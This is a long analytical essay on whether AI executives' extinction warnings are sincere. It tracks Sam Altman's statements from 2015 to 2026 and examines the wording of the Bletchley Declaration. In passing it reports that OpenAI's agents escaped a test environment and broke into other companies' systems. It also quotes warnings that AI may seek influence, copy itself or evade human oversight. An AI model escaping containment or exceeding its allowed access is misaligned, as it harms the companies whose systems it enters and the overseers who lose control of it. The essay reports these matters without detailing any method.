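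The May sentence was vague by choice, since even a very short text can contain a demand. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement of about 30 words that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### The signers' own numbers

The signers' published estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. Most date from after May 2023, so some signers may have changed their minds since signing. The figures for Hendrycks and Yudkowsky also appear in a list by the data journalist Amanda Shendruk. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports the most recent figure for Hinton, which comes from a television interview.

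| Signer | Estimate | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Schneier | No number; sees no such risk | June 2023 | Human extinction |
| Demis Hassabis | Above 0% | February 2024 | Unspecified "doom" |
| Sam Altman | Above 0% | October 2025 | Unspecified "doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 | Human extinction |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" |
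| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 5–50% | May 2011 | Extinction soon after human-level AI |
| Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI | 50% | December 2024 | Unspecified "doom" |
| Dan Hendrycks | Above 80% | December 2023 | Unspecified "doom" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Listed September 2026 | Human extinction |

Schneier and Mostaque signed the same statement, and anyone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could have signed it too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Scribner quotes his more recent view that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which would be a good reason not to sign a sentence that lists AI alongside nuclear war.

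In June 2024 Hinton said his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to account for other experts' opinions. Both figures are honest, but if many experts adjust towards colleagues who don't voice their own fears, the published estimates will be too low.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has data on human extinction. Hinton largely agrees. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". This is a strong objection to using the numbers as forecasts, but it matters less for judging sincerity. A hunch is still a belief, and signers are sincere if they believe what they sign, even on poor grounds.

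### The case that the danger is exaggerated

An executive who warns that AI might end humanity is also telling investors and customers that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Meyer suspected that this helped draw Altman and other company leaders to the May sentence, which made AI sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Such a warning is also safer for a company than admitting to ordinary faults, because customers can't test it and nobody can sue over it. Shendruk adds that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), the public is trusting the expert's reputation, because there is no method to check.

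Another charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Lazar and colleagues complained that the leaders who signed had proposed regulations that would "further cement their power". In the same month Altman had told the US Senate that AI needed regulating and had supported government licences for companies that make the largest models. OpenAI could afford the lawyers and safety tests a licence would require, but a start-up or volunteers giving their model away might not. Fear of extinction would make this barrier look like a way to protect the public.

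Critics also think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Meyer quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about what companies are doing now and "not abt Skynet", the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Shendruk points to a public database of more than 1,600 incidents. In one, scammers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. AI companies might well prefer legislators to focus on a disaster that may never come.

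This last argument works better as a complaint about the statement's effects than as evidence of its signers' motives. McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change for decades, had good reason to fear that AI would compete with it for public attention. He told Meyer that he signed because he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. In the press release, Hendrycks also listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks the world had to address.

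### The reply, and how to test it

Obsolete found that the companies with the most to sell mostly played down fears of AI, which is evidence against the claim that fear sells it. Within weeks of the statement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Zuckerberg had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, since he told an interviewer in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

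This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the technology giants. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were younger, needed investors and may have had more to gain from sounding dramatic. The dates of the earliest warnings are more useful for judging them. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI formally existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Legg gave his estimate in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. Neither man had a product to promote, although a frightening mission can also help a founder attract recruits and backers. Hinton's case is clearer, because he quit his job at Google before he signed.

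The estimates in the table don't fit the marketing theory well either. Altman and Hassabis, who run two of the largest AI developers, gave the vaguest figures, and Hendrycks and Yudkowsky, who sell no models, gave the highest. Amodei's 25% shows that a chief executive can be more specific. Selection partly explains the pattern, since someone who puts the risk above 80% is unlikely to start an AI company.

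Because an executive can sincerely fear AI and also profit from saying so, neither early warnings nor large profits can settle why executives signed the statement. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon's insistence that the fears are "not a marketing stunt", but that can't settle it either. Internal messages from the spring of 2023 would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether executives discussed the statement as publicity.

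The rules a company supports are another test of its motives. A company that wants to protect itself will support licences that burden newcomers and oppose laws aimed at the largest developers, while one that is mainly afraid of AI will accept both. OpenAI opposed Senate Bill 1047, which was aimed at developers of the most expensive models. This is weaker evidence against regulatory capture than it looks, because a company that wanted to choose the rules would have opposed the bill too.

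An anonymous survey could compare estimates of the risk from employees who own large stakes in AI companies, employees who own little, and academics who work on the same systems. If all three groups gave similar estimates, money would be a poor explanation for the warnings. If the estimates rose with the size of the stake, the survey would not show whether employees were deliberately exaggerating or wishfully believing in the power of their product, and the internal messages would matter even more.

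## Sam Altman before different audiences, 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman was writing about the risk of human extinction from AI before he co-founded OpenAI. Since then he has discussed it with a wealthy backer, senators, European regulators, government ministers and his own staff. Following one speaker shows more clearly how wording changes with the audience and the incentives than comparing different signers would. But his beliefs may also have changed over those eleven years.

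### Two blog posts from before OpenAI

In early 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and had little to lose by sounding alarmed on his personal blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an AI pursuing some other goal could wipe people out through indifference rather than malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Of humanity's chances of surviving this, he wrote, "It may not be possible." He did not mean that catastrophe was close or certain, and he thought an engineered virus was more likely to strike, though less likely to kill everyone.

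In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked every government to regulate AI. He wanted officials to monitor companies' progress and, beyond a certain point, to require safeguards such as human approval for each round of self-improvement. AI might solve many of humanity's problems, he wrote, but "in my opinion it is not the default case". He thought ideal rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and did not ask for a general slowdown.

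These posts are the best available baseline for what Altman believed, although within three months he was proposing an AI laboratory of his own. His tone varied from the start. Obsolete records him saying in public in June 2015 that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, so it is poor evidence that he put the risk above 50%.

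When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman had a project to promote, and he described a more manageable danger. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes his expectation that "many, many AIs" would stop "the occasional bad actors". The essay objects that nobody could simply "use" a superhuman intelligence like a microwave. Altman had made much the same point in his February post, which described an AI that kills people while pursuing its own goal.

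### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued Altman and the company in 2024, accusing them of breaking a promise to remain a non-profit. The case made many of the founders' private messages public, and OpenAI released others in its own defence. Both sides had an incentive to choose passages that helped their case.

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world while its researchers earned start-up-like pay. He said the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

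The email was private, but it was a pitch to a rich man already known for his fear of AI, so it is weaker evidence of Altman's beliefs than a note to himself would be. Musk went on to put $38 million into OpenAI, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). At the 2026 trial, he testified that Altman had agreed with him on AI safety and that this mattered a great deal to him (Robertson and Lopatto 2026). The email does show that Altman was using the argument from competition before OpenAI existed.

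The founders worried about whether anyone could control AI and about who would control it. The Verge describes a trial exhibit from 2015 that proposed a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, to which Musk replied that governance was "critical". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a September 2017 message in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, recalled Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". They told Musk that the terms he wanted could give him that kind of power himself. In the same message, years before the public questioned Altman's motives, they asked him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation", because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

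The same correspondence also deals with money. In November 2015 Musk wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp" (an ordinary company) with a non-profit beside it, according to emails that OpenAI published. Fortune (2024) reported that he later called Tesla, his car company, "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". When Musk threatened in 2017 to stop funding OpenAI, Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019.

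Brockman's journal, which also became public through the lawsuit, is more candid. In 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. These entries show that at least one founder wanted to be very rich, but not that he thought the danger was invented, since he could easily have wanted the money and still believed the danger was real.

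OpenAI's public message differed most clearly from its founders' private views on openness. At its launch, OpenAI promised to share its research widely. A few weeks later Sutskever, responding to *Should AI Be Open?*, told the other founders that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI became more powerful, because an unscrupulous group might misuse what OpenAI published. He added that openness meanwhile helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." In this case the founders were more worried in private than the company's public message implied.

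In sworn pretrial testimony, Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo concerned Altman's treatment of colleagues, not his statements about extinction. After the board dismissed Altman, Sutskever soon supported his return. The memo is a reason to look for supporting evidence before taking Altman's word, but it can't show which of his statements about AI were insincere.

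Altman testified that he believed Musk had wanted complete control of the company (FOX 7 Austin, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). On 18 May 2026, after two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury never reached the merits of the complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said the next day that he would appeal, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

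### Two weeks in May 2023

Altman addressed four audiences in the second half of May 2023, too short a time for his views to have changed much. On 16 May he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that was considering how to regulate companies like OpenAI. He told the senators that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so the company had more money at stake than he did.

According to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity. He added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was. Altman had not mentioned jobs in his 2015 posts, but he did not correct the senator. He predicted that future jobs would be better and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

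Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to answer, and Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", adding that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

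Nothing Altman said here was false. Blumenthal had combined two questions, and "significant harm to the world" includes killing everyone. But a senator who knew only this exchange could have concluded that the 2015 warning was about unemployment. In Kuran's terms, Altman censored himself rather than falsifying his view, and his answer was as vague as the cheap-talk model predicts.

He was more direct on OpenAI's own website. The company's next statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, came less than a week after the hearing, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). In it, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever cited "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason to act early. They were building the technology anyway, partly because they expected it to bring "a much better world than what we can imagine today". On 30 May Altman signed the one-sentence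 extinction statement, so he was evidently willing to use the word in public, although he had not used it at the hearing when a senator offered a milder one.

In Europe, Altman was defending a product that OpenAI already sold. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In London on 24 May 2023, he said that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that, according to documents, OpenAI had already lobbied European officials to soften the law. A 2022 OpenAI paper had argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and that general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify all general-purpose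 models as high-risk.

OpenAI could reconcile this with Altman's testimony. He had suggested to the Senate that licences should apply only to models "above a threshold of capabilities", and GPT-3 was far from superintelligence. OpenAI likewise warned in its superintelligence post against applying the same standards to "technology far below this bar". The position is coherent, and many people who fear extinction would accept it. It would also put the strictest rules on products that nobody had yet built and the lightest on those OpenAI was selling. One has to look at what Altman said as more powerful models approached to tell whether the position was principled or convenient.

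### From licences to "disastrous"

Over the next two years Altman said less about extinction and became less keen on regulation. According to Obsolete, he said in an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023 that he didn't expect humanity to die out and that things were "going to be great". His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI doesn't mention extinction and names only one specific drawback, upheaval in the job market, which was the danger Blumenthal had suggested to him sixteen months earlier.

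In December 2024 OpenAI said that Altman would personally give $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration fund. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes that several technology executives were then trying to improve relations with the incoming administration. Federal support would be valuable to OpenAI because it needed enormous data centres. In March 2025 it announced a plan to raise $40 billion.

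On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted light regulation to keep America ahead of China. Two years earlier Altman had suggested that the government license the "development and release" of such models. The models had since become more capable, so by his own threshold argument the case for licences should have grown stronger.

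Altman may have sincerely changed his mind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, and someone who feared Chinese control of superintelligence could reasonably think that delay had become more dangerous. But his new position also matched what the new Senate majority wanted to hear and what OpenAI needed. It isn't possible to separate these motives from his testimony alone.

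A month later, in a blog post TechRadar quoted, Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". His estimate of when it would arrive had shortened from decades to a few years, while his tone had become calmer.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In June 2026, a few days after Anthropic called for the option of a global pause, Altman and his chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could take action "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 29 July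 he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and that he thought slowing down was in everyone's interest. OpenAI had also helped word an employee letter on the subject.

His tone still varied with his audience. In early September, when he was about to address technology ministers from around the world and appear onstage with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, he told Axios, "I don't want to go too doomer here." He added, "It has all gone quite well so far" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). About a week later, after Coxon's resignation, he told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing development, perhaps together with other laboratories (The News International, *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?*, 2026). The ministers could regulate or buy OpenAI's products,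 and the staff could leave. But Coxon had spoken out between the two occasions, so the audience isn't the only possible cause of the change.

On 13 September Altman publicly supported "pacing", saying that it would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). By 30 November he was asking for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", though OpenAI's accompanying post called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) notes that Altman posted this within hours of Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

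OpenAI's conduct was mixed. In August it said that it was "slowing the scaling of some of our most advanced training runs" (OpenAI), but it began training a more powerful model before the month ended. Its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). But in the same week, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat several states' proposals for compulsory outside audits, Axios reported. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that independent audits were "very important", and he backed them again in mid-September 2026, according to Kumar in *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'*.

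### Money, politics or a change of mind

Money explains why Altman softened his language up to 2025, but not what he said afterward. When the trial ended in May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and heading for one of the largest share offerings in history, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the following months, Altman said that his industry might have to slow down, which a chief executive who cared only about the share price would be unlikely to say at such a time. However, a joint slowdown would hurt OpenAI less than stopping alone, because its rivals would lose time too, and OpenAI gives up almost nothing by supporting one before anybody agrees to it.

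As an explanation, the political climate fits Altman's 2025 testimony best. It fits his 2026 statements less well, because the administration was still resisting a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," five days before Altman endorsed pacing. Altman's main statements in June, September and November each came hours or days after a similar one from Anthropic. He may have been protecting OpenAI's reputation with worried researchers and the public, or both companies may have been reacting to the same alarming results. Anthropic's warnings may also have made it safer for Altman to give his own.

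Altman's own explanation is that experience has justified a more balanced view. He told Axios that things had gone "better than people thought" and that there were better tools for dealing with the challenge. Onstage at the ministers' summit, he told Lutnick that OpenAI's leaders were "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. He has also argued that fear can be dangerous. In an interview described by SiliconANGLE, he worried that AI might escape human control, but also that people "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" might take away everyone else's say in the future. If he believes this, he has a principled reason to soften his warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cast doubt on his appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric", since he and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms.

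If Altman sincerely changed his mind, he should have told different audiences roughly the same thing at any one time. His views should have shifted after new evidence rather than after new incentives, and OpenAI's behaviour should have shifted with them. Some of the record fits this pattern. Between 2015 and 2023 he went from thinking that a good outcome was "not the default case" to expecting that things would be "great", and in those years researchers built chatbots that mostly did what people asked. Obsolete accepts that his view may really have changed, but warns that an obedient chatbot is little evidence that anyone could control a superintelligence. The breach of July 2026 was also new evidence, but the month before it Altman had already proposed a body able to slow development.

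Altman could have made many of his statements without changing his mind. Someone who always put the risk of extinction at 10% could call AI the greatest threat to humanity, sign the 2023 statement, and still say that he doesn't think everyone will die. A constant belief doesn't easily explain his answer about jobs in 2023, because he used plainer words elsewhere within days. The best explanation for that is the audience. It also doesn't easily explain why he went from proposing licences to calling them "disastrous" as the systems he wanted to license came closer. That change is best explained by politics and OpenAI's needs, perhaps combined with real fear of China.

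Altman has been most consistent in arguing, as he did in his first email to Musk, that somebody will build this technology and it had better be the right people. He has made this argument to every audience, and it allows him to keep building even if he is as frightened as he said he was in 2015.

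## The Bletchley Declaration and how governments agree on wording

Unlike Altman, who could choose his own words for each audience, ministers who sign a summit declaration can use only words that every other government there will accept. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit is a useful test of how much the need for agreement weakens a text, because it produced both a declaration that 28 countries and the European Union had to accept and several documents that foreign governments could not block.

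### How officials settle a text

The host government usually writes the first draft of a declaration, which lets it choose the subject and structure. Officials in the other governments reply with comments and substitute wording, and the host then circulates a revised version. This can take several rounds. Officials put disputed words in square brackets, so a draft might have both "serious" and "catastrophic" in brackets before "harm". They remove the brackets one pair at a time by finding a synonym, adding a qualifier such as "where appropriate", or conceding one phrase in return for another.

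Governments don't vote on a consensus text, and one that doesn't like a phrase can still let it pass by not objecting. Before signing, each delegation sends the wording to its capital, where the ministries for trade, technology, security and foreign affairs may all want changes. One ministry in one country can therefore hold up a word that everyone else has accepted.

Governments settled the Bletchley text quickly. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a British draft dated 16 October, which officials hoped to finish by 25 October, a week before the summit. The countries agreed to the declaration on the first day, so the summit's discussions almost certainly came too late to influence it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who was there that day, calls the event "more a conference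 than a summit" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He was contrasting it with summits where exhausted leaders argue over wording until four in the morning.

### The law of the least ambitious program

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about international fisheries, proposed the "law of the least ambitious program". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out its three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, states choose according to the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own gains. If these hold, states can agree only on "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

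Suppose five delegations are negotiating a declaration whose strength can range from 0, meaning no declaration, to 10. They prefer strengths of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2. The median is 7, so a vote would probably produce a fairly strong text. But any delegation can block the text, including the one that wants a 2. The other four would all rather have a 2 than no declaration, so the consensus text ends up near 2.

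"Near" allows for some bargaining. If delegations dislike a text more the further it is from what they want, the fifth finds a 4 as bad as no declaration, because both are two points from its preference. A host who could credibly make a take-it-or-leave-it offer might therefore get almost 4. If the fifth delegation also feared blame for wrecking the summit as much as one more point of distance, it would accept up to 5. Isolating a reluctant government does sometimes work. Hovi and Sprinz describe European negotiations in the 1980s over pollution from large combustion plants, in which Britain was the most reluctant government. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it gave way.

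The host could leave out the fifth delegation, and then the least ambitious of the rest would want a 6. Underdal later added that only a "pivotal" state, one the agreement can't do without, really has a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States had rejected it. At a summit on frontier AI, the host could probably publish a declaration without one of the smaller countries, but a declaration without the United States or China would be worth much less.

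The example also shows that a mild consensus text reveals little about what its signers believe. The text would end up near 2 whether the first four delegations all wanted a 10 or all wanted a 3. A mild text shows only that at least one important government wanted it mild, or that none wanted it strong. A strong phrase is more informative because every signer must have been willing to tolerate it.

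Underdal's law doesn't cover every negotiation, since some international bodies vote. But Hovi and Sprinz cite data on environmental agreements showing that the written rules called for unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, while governments used one or the other in practice in 79%.

### What the governments signed

The United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were among the signatories of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The best-known passage warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. It was remarkable that so many governments accepted this wording, including the United States and China, which were in open conflict over AI chips.

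The draft that Milligan and Deutsch saw contained the same warning, but the wording around it changed in the last two weeks.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Harm from models' "most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from models' "most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and control are "the most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" from misuse and control |
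| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

Most of the changes made the text milder. The word "dangerous" appears in other passages that Bloomberg quoted from the draft and its accompanying papers, but nowhere in the declaration. The biggest loss was the idea that an AI system might itself try to gain influence. That idea explained what people who fear loss of control are afraid of. Without it, readers could take "issues of control" in the final text to mean software faults. The British hosts had been blunter still when they planned the meeting. Their *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named "loss of control risks" as one of the summit's two main subjects, a phrase also missing from the declaration.

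The consensus explanation predicts that drafts will be stronger than the final text. But "catastrophic" stayed in, and "serious" is arguably stronger than "significant". It also isn't public who asked for each change, and British officials could have made some on their own initiative.

The commitments are much weaker than the warning. Most of the declaration's verbs are "welcome", "recognise", "note", "affirm" and "encourage", which diplomats use when they do not want to promise anything. The strongest is "resolve", which occurs four times, as the governments resolve to work together, to intensify their cooperation, to support a network of scientific research and to sustain a global dialogue. "Must" occurs once, in the statement that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which doesn't specify who has to consider it. Many of the promises are also qualified. The phrases "as appropriate"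 and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, once in the undertaking to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI.

The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", although the heads of three frontier companies had signed a statement about extinction five months earlier. It gives no probabilities, sets no limits on training, requires no licences or inspections, imposes no penalties, and specifies no level of capability at which developers should stop. It also doesn't mention military AI.

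Underdal's law treats ambition as a single scale, which fits the Bletchley text badly because the governments described the danger in fairly strong terms but promised almost no action. This makes sense if calling a risk catastrophic commits a government to nothing, while a limit on training would burden the countries where companies train models.

### What China's signature cost

Inviting China was controversial in Britain. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that the former prime minister Liz Truss criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for the invitation. Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". His deputy, Oliver Dowden, offered the critics a compromise, saying it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among "like-minded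 countries" (Fortune, 2023).

Matt Clifford, who negotiated for Sunak, went to Beijing before the summit and found that he was largely "pushing on an open door". In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, he says the summit had a thicker layer of agreement among Western countries and a global layer that the British said from the start would be "thin". So before anyone argued about wording, the hosts had decided to accept a weak text in return for China's signature.

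Neither Clifford nor the reporters say which phrases governments traded, but the declaration's text and the summit speeches provide some clues. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". According to Henshall, he was alluding to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington had tightened two weeks before. The declaration doesn't mention chips, but it welcomes policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, refers five times to working through existing forums, and lets countries' approaches differ according to "national circumstances". China for its part accepted a reference to protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms.

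Other governments may have wanted the same phrases. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted any agreement to fit its AI legislation. The declaration's sentence about sorting AI risks into categories suits the AI Act, which sorts them that way. Nigeria or India would have had their own reasons to ask for help with AI capacity.

China may not have been the delegation that wanted a 2. When Clifford visited the Beijing Academy of AI, he heard about the same dangers that worry Western researchers, including AI systems that copy themselves. Fortune noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration's because of AI's "existential risk to humanity". Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese officials had approved a similar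 paper in advance, but added that Beijing might be buying time for its own AI companies to catch up. The United States might also have been reluctant. Martin writes that Vice-President Kamala Harris's speech made clear that Washington was focused on practical problems rather than existential ones.

On the second day, as in the example, a smaller group agreed on a stronger and more definite text. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group backed a plan for governments to test new models before release, though the plan still relied on the companies' cooperation. China was not on the list, but this doesn't show that it had been the obstacle, because 17 other signatories of the declaration were missing too.

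### The same meeting without a veto

On the first day, participants also split into eight round tables, and the British published a summary of each under their own authority. The group discussing loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, went well beyond the declaration. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule out such a threat from future ones. It also said that tighter limits on some kinds of frontier AI work, and "potentially even a pause", might be suitable.

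The groups at other tables were also more direct. One wanted AI companies to improve their safety policies "in months, not years" and thought company policies could not replace regulation. Another wanted "non-removable off switches" and thought AI developers should have to prove it safe. A third used the word "existential" for a different danger, the threat that existing AI poses to democracy and human rights.

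The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government issued at the end of the summit, lists eight "more ambitious policies" for later meetings to discuss. One was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Governments might apply this test before release to all new models or only to those above a certain level of capability. Other suggestions were to turn voluntary commitments into law, let governments test models during training, and require an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The declaration contains none of these policies, and even one would have made it much stronger.

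Academics, companies and campaigners sat at the round tables alongside governments, and the summaries rarely show who held which view, so they don't establish that governments wanted a pause and proof of safety until somebody vetoed them. "It was suggested" in the chair's statement could refer to a suggestion from one professor. The British may also have supplied some of the language. A week earlier, the Government Office for Science (2023) had published a paper on future risks, for which it consulted more than 50 experts. The Journal (2023) quotes the paper's finding that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems. The summary of the loss-of-control table uses the same words, so it may record wording that a British official had drafted and nobody at the table disputed.

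The round tables on the second day are another reason for caution. British ministers chaired them and foreign governments had no veto over the summaries, but the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* notes for that day are milder than the declaration. They mention deepfakes, elections and AI's potential benefits for healthcare and the climate, but not loss of control. This is partly because the ministers had been asked to discuss opportunities and next steps. Still, removing the veto evidently wasn't enough to make politicians talk about catastrophe, and it also mattered who attended and what they were asked to discuss.

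The papers the British government published before the summit come closest to showing what its experts thought. Its discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, covers misuse, harm to society and loss of control. A forum post, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, quotes the paper's statement that many experts think loss of control is a real possibility and "could be permanent and catastrophic". The paper also calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The Government Office for Science reported that many experts saw an existential threat as having "very low likelihood and few plausible routes". Sunak presented the papers as "being honest with people about the risks", according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. But the government also stated that the discussion paper did not represent its policy.

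Compared with these papers, the declaration left out both the frightening parts and the disagreement. Governments that thought extinction a serious possibility and governments that thought the idea absurd could both sign it, because "catastrophic" might mean the end of humanity or a very bad cyberattack. Martin describes "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley between people who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's Yann LeCun, and people like himself who saw a series of separate, manageable security problems. If ministers were as divided as the experts, the vague text represented their views fairly well.

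British officials have since been more explicit when speaking for Britain alone. In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. This is close to the idea that disappeared from the Bletchley draft. Although McCallum did not need foreign governments to agree to his wording, he still followed the warning with a promise to choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering".

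### The case for vague wording

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the result "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford, similarly objected that it is easy to get governments to agree that a new technology matters but hard to set limits on it. Clifford thought this was fair.

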